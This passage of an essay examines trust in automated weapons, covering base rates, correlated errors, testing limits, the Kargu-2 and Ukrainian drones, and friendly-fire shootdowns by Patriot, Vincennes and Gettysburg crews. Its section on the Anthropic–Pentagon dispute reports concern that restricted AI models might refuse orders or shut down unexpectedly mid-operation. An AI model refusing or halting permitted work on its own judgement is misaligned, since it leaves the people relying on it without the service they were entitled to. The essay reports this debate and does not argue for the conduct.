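|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| Deferential reviewer | 9.5 | 17.8 | 35% |
| Critical reviewer | 9.0 | 4.0 | 70% |

On paper, a human approves every attack, whichever reviewer is on duty. The deferential reviewer, who shows the automation bias described earlier, prevents about two wrong attacks in 20.

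In the mass attack, the critical reviewer, with the same habits, would save eight harmless objects but let through about 24 real missiles, any of which might sink a ship. A commander who requires approval for every shot on a quiet day may therefore have good reason to drop the requirement during a raid, provided that somebody restores it afterwards.

The table also assumes that the reviewer can tell false alarms from real threats, which is difficult if person and machine use the same sensor picture. A descending airliner that the computer mistakes for an attacker probably looks like one to the operator too, because both judge it by the same height, speed and course, so their errors are correlated. Suppose the operator, working alone, would mistake 5 per cent of harmless tracks for hostile ones, and the computer 2 per cent. If the errors were independent, both would misidentify the same 0.1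 per cent of harmless tracks, or about one of the 990. If the operator instead makes the same mistake on half the tracks the computer gets wrong, the shared errors rise to 1 per cent, or about ten tracks. Deferring to the computer increases this overlap, but it would exist even if the operator never saw the computer's label.

A check is most useful when it draws on evidence from a separate source. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had orders to report an attack, but he judged that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles and reported a malfunction instead. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the satellites' false alarm. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, retells the case in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre,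 2016) to show what a human can add. Petrov drew on his knowledge of strategy, which the satellites could not supply. An air-defence crew could get independent evidence from a radio call to the aircraft, a flight schedule or a different type of sensor, if there is time.

Scharre is less convincing when he counts the operator as one of three independent safeguards that failed in the first Patriot shootdown of 2003. By his own account, the operator accepted the computer's identification, so the operator's judgment was not independent of the computer's.

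### Many engagements and identical weapons

A small chance of error in one engagement becomes a large chance over many. If p is the probability that a single engagement hits the wrong target, the probability that n independent engagements all go right is (1 − p)^n, so the probability of at least one wrong attack is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With an error rate of one in 1,000 engagements, the chance of at least one error is about 10 per cent over 100 engagements, 63 per cent over 1,000 and 95 per cent over 3,000. A gunner who fires a few times in a war may never see an error, while the general who commands every battery should expect one. Both can be well informed and still trust the weapon to different degrees.

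Scharre gives the example of a weapon with a one in 10,000 chance of attacking friendly forces each time it encounters them. A minister told it was 99.99 per cent safe might approve it. But the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, estimated that Patriot batteries had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. At one error in 10,000, that many encounters would produce hundreds of attacks on friendly forces. The Patriots' actual error rate was far lower, but they still shot down two allied aircraft.

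The formula requires engagements to be independent, and those of identical weapons may not be. If 1,000 drones each attack once, with an average error rate of one in 1,000 and independent errors, the force should expect about one wrong attack and has less than a one in 1,000 chance of more than five. If every error instead comes from one flaw in their shared software, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that nothing goes wrong and a 0.1 per cent chance that all 1,000 attack the wrong target. The average is one wrong attack in either case, so a buyer cannot tell from the average error rate whether a fleet's errors are independent or share a cause.

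When eight American F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, all their onboard computer systems shut down. The failure caused no harm. The date line's location was well known, but no test had shown how crossing it would affect the software.

Scharre contrasts this with people, who differ enough that thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same mistake at once. That is true of individual slips, but less so of crews who have learned the same drill, read the same display and kept the same default settings. Differences between people protect a force only to the extent that its training and procedures allow them to disagree with the machine.

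### Damage before anyone can intervene

Scharre's main argument concerns a weapon's damage potential, which he defines as the harm it could do after it starts to go wrong and before a person can correct it. This depends on how destructive the weapon is, how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel and how long people take to notice the problem and stop it. If a gun engages a new target every ten seconds and its crew needs a minute to understand the fault, it can attack six targets before the crew acts, even if they have a stop button.

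To isolate the effect of autonomy, Scharre compares weapons that attack enemy radars and could all use the same seeker and software. The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that the crew already knows or suspects is there. If its seeker cannot tell friendly radars from hostile ones, it can attack a friendly radar only if one is in view during those minutes. The Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, over 30 times as long, so a Harpy with the same fault has far more opportunity to find a wrong target, though it can destroy only one. A hypothetical drone that carries several missiles and needs no approval could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out. If the same drone needed a controller's approval before each shot, it might still make the first mistake, but the controller could prevent the next.

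The argument is about how bad an error could become, and Scharre accepts that an autonomous weapon might make fewer errors than one under human control. A force that wanted only to minimise the average number of people killed by mistake could reasonably choose the autonomous weapon, even though its worst case is worse. The case for caution is strongest where many errors at once would do more harm than the same number spread over a year. For example, drones patrolling a tense border could attack a neighbour's forces and start a war.

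Limits on time, area and number of engagements directly reduce the damage a weapon can do. A weapon that searches half the area for half as long will usually meet fewer harmless objects that it could mistake for targets. A cap on the number of attacks works even when nobody knows the error rate. If a drone may fire only twice before it has to wait for a person, a hidden flaw can cause at most two wrong attacks. In a large fleet, the cap has to cover all the weapons that share the flaw, because 1,000 drones allowed two attacks each could make 2,000 wrong attacks. These limits do not make the first attack more accurate, and one missile can destroy an airliner.

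Requiring a person to approve each shot can also be dangerous in combat. Scharre counts more than 30 countries with air and missile defences that can fire under human supervision, because a large salvo could otherwise overwhelm the crew. The defences he describes have narrow limits. They protect a manned ship, vehicle or base, they attack objects and not people, and someone on the spot can physically switch them off.

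In *The Devil You Know* (Clark and McLemore, 2019), two US Navy officers propose changing the limits as the threat changes. They call AI "restrained" when operators slow it down enough to understand it and "unrestrained" when it may act faster than they can follow. The commander of an aircraft carrier's escort could unrestrain the ships' close-in defences in a crisis and restrain them again once tensions fell. Clark and McLemore acknowledge that this could increase friendly fire. Judging by the base-rate calculation, the danger would be greatest in the tense days before any shooting, when the defences are already unrestrained but nearly every track is still harmless.

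### Trusting a weapon before it is launched

People place their trust in a weapon like the Harpy before launch, when testers certify it and a commander decides that the certificate covers the mission. American policy allows this. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that a person can exercise that judgment by assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself.

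A clean record can mislead testers as well as crews. After n independent trials without an error, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that the weapon's error rate is below about 3/n. Ruling out an error rate above one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without an error. Simulation can provide that many trials, but the result then depends on how well the simulation matches real combat.

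Even that confidence applies only to conditions like those in the test. Engineers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the data used to build or test a system and the data it receives in use. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024) reviewed 45 studies from 2013 to 2023 and concluded that nobody can fully assure an autonomous weapon's reliability in the field, because its parts interact unpredictably and military operations bring unexpected situations. It also describes AI as brittle, meaning that it can struggle with tasks only slightly different from those it was designed for. Object recognition has improved since many of those studies appeared, but a higher score on familiar images does not show what a system will do with unfamiliar ones. Clark and McLemore give the example of a robotic aircraft that has trained in open sky and gets into serious trouble in congested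 airspace. The trouble comes from trusting the aircraft with a different task, rather than from a breakdown.

In war, the enemy creates some of the unfamiliar conditions deliberately. An enemy who learns what a seeker looks for can build decoys that match it, send false signals or move in ways that provoke a predictable mistake. Scharre points out that nobody is trying to sabotage a nuclear power station or a spacecraft in this way, so even the safety record of a well-run civilian industry may be too optimistic a guide to the safety of autonomous weapons. The weak points can be strange. In 2015, researchers produced images that looked to people like static or wavy lines, but which image-recognition networks identified as animals or other objects with more than 99.6 per cent confidence.

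Commanders may also hear a lower estimate of the risk than the testers would give. After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about one in 100 among working engineers to one in 100,000 among managers. NASA lost a second shuttle less than 100 missions later. A commander in the field is further from the engineers than NASA's managers were and has less opportunity to ask what the tests left out.

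### Kargu-2 and Ukraine's drones

The best-known report of a weapon searching for people by itself comes from Libya, but it is too ambiguous to support many conclusions. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts described fighting the year before, in which forces of Libya's Government of National Accord pursued retreating troops allied with the commander Khalifa Haftar. The Red Cross (ICRC) legal casebook reprints the passage in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. According to the panel, combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish attack drone, hunted down and "remotely engaged" the troops and their convoys. The panel said the autonomous systems were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

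The word "or" makes it unclear whether the Kargu-2 or an ordinary remote-controlled drone carried out the attacks. A weapon that can attack without a data link also does not always do so. KPBS (2021), an American public broadcaster, reported that the Kargu-2 can be operated autonomously or manually. Its maker denied that it could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), from West Point's centre for the law of war, calls the episode a "possible use" and notes that the panel did not say for certain that such systems had killed anyone. Even if the drone chose its own targets, the passage does not record how many it identified correctly, so the episode is not evidence that such a weapon is reliable or unreliable.

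Drones in Ukraine show a more limited kind of autonomy, which people often confuse with searching for targets. Jamming tends to cut a small drone's radio link as it nears its target. To get round this, a pilot can lock the drone on to a vehicle in the video feed, after which onboard software follows the image and flies the last stretch by itself. Such a drone is semi-autonomous because a person has selected the target. The pilot trusts the software only to follow that vehicle for the remaining seconds. The attack can still go wrong if smoke hides the vehicle, a similar one crosses in front, or the soldiers inside surrender after the pilot has lost the link. A drone that flies to an area and chooses a vehicle there must also distinguish military trucks from civilian ones, and a good record on the final approach is no evidence that it can.

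Descriptions of the war in 2026 do not always distinguish between the two. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a treaty, states in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) that armed forces are now deploying autonomous weapons in Ukraine, while Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in February of "partially autonomous weapons" there. Both can be right, because many types of drone are in use and the same airframe can carry different software. A buyer who hears that autonomous drones have proved effective in Ukraine should ask which task they performed.

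### Whether machines could do better than soldiers

An unreliable weapon can still be better than the alternative. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in 2015 that robots could reduce civilian casualties and that calls to ban them were premature. He reasoned that soldiers are afraid, tired and sometimes vengeful, and that under stress they may interpret what they see to fit what they expect. A robot, in his view, does not act out of anger, can quickly combine information from many sensors and, because it does not need to protect itself, can hold fire until there is more certainty.

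The last of these is the most relevant to mistaken identity. A soldier at a checkpoint who waits too long may die, so soldiers sometimes shoot on weak evidence. The designers of an unmanned weapon can set a stricter test for what counts as hostile, which lowers the false-alarm rate but misses more real threats. They can accept that when only the machine is at risk, but it is much less attractive for a gun protecting a ship with 300 people on board.

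Freedom from fear and anger may prevent some atrocities, but it does not stop a classifier from mistaking a tractor for a tank. Even if the system identifies a target correctly, the attack may be unlawful. Cools and Maathuis report that attempts to turn rules of engagement and IHL into software have mostly failed, and that there is no practical way to reproduce the judgement that proportionality requires. This weakens Arkin's case most in towns and least in places with few civilians, such as under the sea.

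A fair test would give people and machines the same targets, information and time, with hostile and harmless objects in the proportions expected in use. It would also test people working with the machine, who may do better or worse than either alone. The testers would report false alarms separately for each set of conditions, have an opposing team try to deceive the weapon, and look for single faults that could affect the whole fleet. After deployment, they would need records of near misses, wrong attacks and the total number of attacks. If a machine makes half as many errors per attack as a soldier but is cheap enough for its owners to attack five times as often, there will be two and a half times as many wrong attacks.

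Some armed services have earned this kind of reliance. Between 1915 and 1963, the US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. It then introduced SUBSAFE, a programme of strict checks on design, materials, construction and testing, and by 2003 it had lost no submarine certified under the programme. Scharre doubts that many other services or countries could match that discipline across large numbers of autonomous weapons. Still, the example shows that trust can rest on a long public record instead of a manufacturer's figure.

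### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, one of its suppliers, disagreed publicly about whether AI was reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The US military already used Anthropic's Claude models widely for tasks such as intelligence analysis and planning. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful" uses, but Anthropic refused to permit fully autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans.

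Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that today's frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models, "are simply not reliable enough" to power them. He added that such weapons needed oversight and guardrails "which don't exist today", and that the Pentagon had not accepted an offer of joint research to make the systems more reliable. His claim concerned models like Claude, so it does not show that the much simpler computer in a Phalanx is unfit for its job.

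Pentagon officials objected to Anthropic's restrictions without claiming that Claude was ready to choose targets. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the department had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons, but that the restrictions could jeopardise military operations. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, was more open about wanting autonomy. In a podcast interview covered in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he imagined having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile that a human operator might not be able to pick out. He considered an autonomous response low-risk because it would take place in space, against an incoming missile. He also mentioned a laser that shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers, and said that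 the military was working out how much autonomy to allow based on the risk.

Michael's examples favour autonomy because few harmless objects behave like an incoming hypersonic missile, and an interceptor that chases a false alarm in space is unlikely to kill anyone. They support autonomy for those tasks but provide little evidence about a drone that has to find fighters in a town. Michael said Anthropic had offered exceptions for the missile scenario and for a drone swarm, and he had rejected this approach because he could not predict every use over the next 20 years. Anthropic disputes parts of his account. By his account, the two sides disagreed less about missile defence than about who should decide, case by case, whether the technology was good enough.

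They also meant different things by reliability. Amodei was asking whether the model would make the right decision, while Michael wanted a "reliable, steady partner" that would not withdraw its technology during an operation. Commanders risk overtrusting a model that misidentifies targets, but they have reason not to depend on one that might refuse an order or stop working, even when its judgement is good.

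The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one, citing the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A month earlier, a judge in San Francisco had struck down a parallel designation under a different law. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

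The appeals court was deciding whether the Pentagon could lawfully exclude a supplier, so it did not need to find out how often Claude would misidentify a target. Neither Amodei's statement nor Michael's examples include an error rate. The Congressional Research Service wrote in April that no frontier model was publicly known to be operating inside an autonomous weapon, so neither man's judgement could be checked against a public combat record.

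## Shootdowns by air-defence systems: what trust had to do with them

When an air-defence system shoots down the wrong aircraft, there is usually an inquiry that can compare what the computer displayed with what the crew believed. These accidents are therefore some of the best evidence of how trust goes wrong in combat. In both Patriot shootdowns of 2003, soldiers accepted a computer's false identification. In the deadliest case, in 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* misread correct data from their computer.

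### The RAF Tornado, March 2003

At 2.48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado over Kuwait and killed both its crew. The soldiers had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They challenged it through the identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which sends a signal that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. They received no answer and, with about a minute to decide, they fired.

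The RAF's board of inquiry found that the computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered the many types in use around the world. A Tornado starting its descent to land met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq, according to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

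The Tornado did not reply because its IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also shared a second, unencrypted IFF mode, but the battery could not use it because its equipment did not have the codes. The missing reply was weaker evidence than it must have seemed, because the computer already took the lack of an IFF reply into account when it classified a track. A crew that saw the missile symbol and then got no reply was partly counting the same failure twice.

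The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working without the wider picture of the airspace. The board thought a crew with that picture would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

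The crew's only remaining check was to wait, since the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting could have been fatal if the missile had been real, and the Army had trained its Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had concentrated on generic threats and had not taught them to spot false alarms. *Machine Failing* (Ding 2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, cites evidence that testers had already found that Patriots could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The crew did overtrust the computer's classification, but the Army had neither corrected this known problem nor told its trainees about it.

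The RAF board listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the Patriot and how the Army used it. US Central Command gave a narrower explanation, blaming the misidentification on the failed transponder. Its investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement. Nobody faced charges or discipline, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

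### The Navy F/A-18, April 2003

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted an additional check before a Patriot fired. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could launch until somebody returned them to ready. In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley (2017) describes the second shootdown, which happened under this arrangement ten days later. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s and later led the laboratory's investigation of both shootdowns.

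On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* from central Iraq. A Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile, and the command centre for several batteries recorded it as one. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front detected the same supposed missile and concluded that it was under attack. Central Command's investigators found that the operators had grown "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile", according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

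Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference, and Ding explains that Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could produce the trajectory of a ballistic missile that did not exist. If they are right, the agreement between the batteries was poor confirmation, because having a second battery nearby helped to cause the error.

Accounts differ on who decided to fire. According to Central Command's summary, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. According to Hawley, the centre's tactical director, who was in charge there, said, "Bring your launchers to ready," and meant only to prepare. The director either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were still in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher would fire at once. The interceptor then used its own seeker to look for a ballistic missile and found White's jet instead. If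 Hawley's account is right, nobody chose the moment of firing, and the extra check that commanders had added because they distrusted the system failed because the director did not realise that it would fire when the launchers came back on.

Robert Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, reported a similar sequence for the Texas television station CBS 11. Riggs had travelled with the battalion, but much of his account of the shootdown comes from unnamed Army sources and appeared before the official findings. According to these sources, the crew could have called up data showing whether the object was flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone could look. About 100 miles to the south, another battery's radar also showed White's flight leader as a ballistic missile. Its officers had more time. Despite orders to launch, they held fire until they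 could examine the flight data, and the flight leader survived.

Before the invasion, Riggs watched false missiles appear on the battalion's screens. He once saw an employee of Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the operations centre shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs that they had nearly brought down a Navy F-18. An internal Army document recorded that a battery in Jordan had also seen false missiles before the war, and that units in Kuwait had not heard about it. The battalion's soldiers therefore knew that the Patriot could display false targets, but Riggs's sources said that the track on 2 April looked much more credible than the earlier ones and was predicted to hit the battery itself.

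The day after White's death, the same battery's screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft. None of the battalion's data recorders was working, so investigators had no full electronic record to check people's memories against.

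An Army board of inquiry recommended that the tactical director receive a reprimand from a general for failing to abort the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. In December 2004 a Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father, who had flown in Vietnam, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

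### How many engagements, and how many mistakes

Published figures for the share of Patriot engagements in 2003 that were mistakes range from 18 to 25 per cent, because they count different things. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) gives 11 engagements by US units, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent were mistakes. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley loosely calls all 11 "ballistic missile engagements", although two were against aircraft and the computer had labelled one of these, the Tornado, as a different type of missile.

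Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, or 25 per cent. In one of them, between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the radar with a missile. Nobody was hurt, and the Patriot did not fire. The Defense Science Board (2005) also counts three fratricide incidents but states that Patriots fired in only two. Excluding the F-16 incident, Patriots fired on friendly aircraft in two of 11 engagements.

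Even that figure covers only the times a Patriot fired. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the Patriots shot down roughly one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties. The two rates differ so much because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

### Why the Army trusted the Patriot

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, commander of the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". His question implied that the operators were the problem. Hawley's team eventually traced the causes of the accidents back more than 20 years.

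The Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s designed to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few harmless objects fly there, and the Army could tolerate a high risk of error during a nuclear attack. The Patriot, however, operates in lower airspace full of aircraft. Its automatic mode was also nearly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator could steer an engagement. When the Army fielded the Patriot in 1984, it advised against using the mode.

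That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraqi ballistic missiles came too fast for people to manage each step of an engagement. Hawley writes that the Army came home very confident in the system, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. It then cut its operators' training and staffed the batteries with less experienced crews. The war's record did not justify such confidence. Ding recounts that in the last days of the war, a timing error in the software stopped a Patriot battery from intercepting an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran.

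Hawley's team gave two causes for the shootdowns. The first was what it called "undisciplined automation", meaning that designers had automated every function they could and left operators to monitor the result. This closely resembles what Parasuraman and Riley call abuse of automation. The second was misuse of automation by crews, including automation bias. The team avoided putting too much blame on the crews, because decisions by designers, testers, trainers and commanders had made them likely to defer to the machine.

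Hawley is not a neutral witness, because he had warned the Army in a 1992 paper about relying on the automatic mode and the accidents vindicated him. But people with less at stake reached similar conclusions. The Army's own board criticised "fascination with and blind faith in technology" and said that crews had practised drills by rote instead of learning to think critically. The Defense Science Board found that the largely automatic way of operating suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for the war the crews fought.

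### USS *Vincennes*, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the *Vincennes* was in Iranian waters in the Strait of Hormuz, fighting Iranian boats, when an airliner, Iran Air flight 655, took off from Iran and flew towards it. The ship carried Aegis, a radar and computer system that tracks aircraft, helps identify them and can guide missiles against them. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

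The decision to fire came about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar. The official investigation found that Aegis supplied correct altitude data throughout, showing that the aircraft was climbing, as an airliner would after take-off. Crew members reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacker might. If they had accepted the computer's altitude figures without question, they would have been less likely to shoot.

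The Navy and Congress put much of the blame on stress and on "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack interpret the evidence to fit that expectation. The crew had reason to expect an attack because an Iraqi jet had hit the *Stark* in the same waters a year earlier, and there had been intelligence warnings of an attack that weekend.

Ding favours explanations that involve the display. The Aegis screen did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. To find out during a battle, an operator had to compare altitude readings taken at different times, using mental arithmetic, a scratch pad or a calculator. Someone may also have mistaken the decreasing distance to the aircraft for its altitude and read it out.

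A reconstruction by Kristen Ann Dotterway, a Navy officer, also raises the possibility that the crew looked up data for the wrong aircraft. Aegis gives each radar track a number, and the airliner's was at first 4474. The system may then have merged it with another ship's track under the number 4131 and given 4474 to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. A crew member who asked about 4474 would have received accurate data about the Navy aircraft, which really was descending. The system did not alert the crew that the number had changed.

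If Dotterway is right, the crew relied too much on the machine, but only by assuming that a track number would stay with the same aircraft. That is different from accepting the machine's judgement about what the aircraft was. The evidence does not settle whether the false reports of a descent came from the renumbering, misreading under stress or both. None of these explanations supports a general lesson that crews should trust their computers less. The *Vincennes* crew needed to check its conclusion against the altitude data, and needed a screen that made this easy.

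The Pentagon punished nobody aboard the ship. Ding counts more than 70 references to the captain, Will Rogers, in the 153-page investigation report. RCA, the company that developed Aegis, does not appear in it.

### USS *Gettysburg*, 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet just after its two crew members ejected, and both survived. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. The *Gettysburg* also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

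The crew of the *Gettysburg* believed they were shooting at anti-ship cruise missiles. The *Truman*'s aircraft had attacked Houthi forces in Yemen hours before, and the Houthis had responded sooner than expected with drones and cruise missiles. Sailors on board thought all friendly aircraft had already landed, and the two jets appeared as "unknown" instead of friendly.

Several systems that might have corrected the mistake were working badly, according to the Navy investigation released in December 2025. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes repeated IFF failures and a degraded Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. A helicopter landing had forced the ship to reduce its main radar's coverage until shortly before it fired, and the radar plane overhead also had problems. Air Force Times reports that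 Link 16 had been down for about three hours earlier that evening.

These were equipment faults, and trust became a problem because the people on watch did not know about them. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the watch had recently changed over and that the new operators were unaware the IFF was malfunctioning. Investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. A crew that believes its IFF works will take a missing friendly reply as a sign of danger, even though the missing reply means almost nothing when the IFF is broken. The watch's trust might have been reasonable a month earlier but was mistaken that night, which is the failure of temporal specificity that Lee and See describe.

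Despite these faults, investigators judged that the captain's decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to him, and found "multiple data points" that should have identified the jets as friendly. He had lost situational awareness, and his team could not help him regain it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames a lack of joint training, strike-group cohesion and "forceful backup", the Navy's term for subordinates speaking up when they think a superior is wrong. The *Gettysburg* had operated with the rest of the group on only seven of the 45 days before the incident.

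The same weakness slowed the response. The strike group's lawyer was one of the first people in the group to see that something was wrong, after noticing friendly symbols where there had been a cruise missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. Both missiles had long since reached or passed their targets by then, but the delay could have led to the loss of more aircraft if the ship had kept firing.

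The Navy replaced the captain, Justin Hodges, about a month later. It says it took action against everyone whose conduct called for it, but it has blacked out the names and any punishments. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote that he himself had failed to assess the total risk in the strike group. Investigators found that the aircrew were upset at an apparent lack of accountability and at seeing nothing done to prevent another shootdown.

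Fratricide can happen without an automated battery or a cruiser. In March 2026, a Kuwaiti fighter pilot reportedly shot down American F-15E fighters over Kuwait. If that account is right, a person apparently made the mistaken identification. But fighter pilots also depend on radar, IFF and what controllers tell them by radio, so the incident would not show that pilots are more or less reliable than air-defence computers. To apportion blame, investigators would need to know what the pilot saw and heard before firing.

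### Operators, organisations or software

Automation bias explains the Patriot shootdowns better than it explains the other cases. In both shootdowns, people accepted a label that they might have disproved by checking the object's later path or speed. But two batteries with the same equipment responded differently to White's flight. The one that held fire had more time and was not thought to be the target. Both batteries had similar reasons to trust the Patriot, so the difference in their situations probably mattered more than any difference in their attitudes.

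Kahn and colleagues, in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, focus on the organisation instead. They compare the Patriot with Aegis because both can find, identify and engage targets under human supervision, but the Army and Navy have governed them very differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the Patriot's default mode. The Navy assigns several qualified sailors to identify a track, and they can do the work by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that IFF equipment may malfunction and makes the sailors on watch responsible for the result. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army had built in a bias towards the machine and the Navy a bias towards the human, and that the *Vincennes* shows the Navy's approach has risks too.

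The comparison shows that people can use the same kind of technology with very different habits, but it is weaker as an explanation of the accidents. The manual appeared three years after the *Vincennes* fired, so it is poor evidence of how that crew had trained. The manual also states that sailors who are short of time and cannot get a correct IFF response "must assume that the contact is an enemy". The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado reasoned in much the same way. The *Gettysburg* accident came a month after Kahn and colleagues published. The ship belonged to the service with the supposed bias towards human judgement, but its crew also mistook aircraft for missiles when the aircraft had no working identification.

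Ding considers an earlier cause, the way the military buys software. The usual method is the "waterfall" model, in which officials first set the requirements, a contractor then designs and builds the system, and operators try it only near the end, when basic changes are too expensive. Ding argues that this method produces confusing displays, hides faults that operators would have found early, and leaves known faults in place.

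His best evidence comes from the *Vincennes*. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA in the 1970s, had served in Vietnam on ships with forerunners of Aegis. He argued for an indicator showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and even screamed at his boss about it, but lost. Jaffe recalled that after the company sent the Navy its software requirements, the Navy responded with a single meeting that lasted a few hours. Three weeks after the shootdown, government auditors reported, based on interviews held before it, that tests of Aegis had been unrealistic because crews could guess when a simulated attack was coming and from which direction.

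The Patriot case also involved a known fault. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted IFF mode had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many exercises. The Board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. In the *Gettysburg* case, a Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet.

Ding's theory explains why faults exist better than it explains when they cause deaths. The waterfall model was the normal way to develop American military software, including systems that never shot down an airliner. His example of the alternative is the flight-planning software that the US Air Force used in the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. When it began to fail, its developers repaired it within 12 hours. Ding acknowledges that this was a single mission in which mistakes had different consequences. He also doubts that more experienced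 Patriot crews could have prevented many accidents, since they would still have had little time or information. That is persuasive for the Tornado, but the battery that spared White's flight leader had enough time and information.

Bad software and deferential crews can both contribute to the same accident. A better altitude display might have saved flight 655 even with a frightened crew, and a more sceptical Patriot battery might have caught a false track that the engineers had failed to remove. But the choice of explanation affects who is held accountable. As Ding points out, military officers usually run these inquiries and tend not to implicate senior procurement officials. An inquiry that starts when the target appears on the radar will mostly find fault with the operators.

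### What changed after 2003

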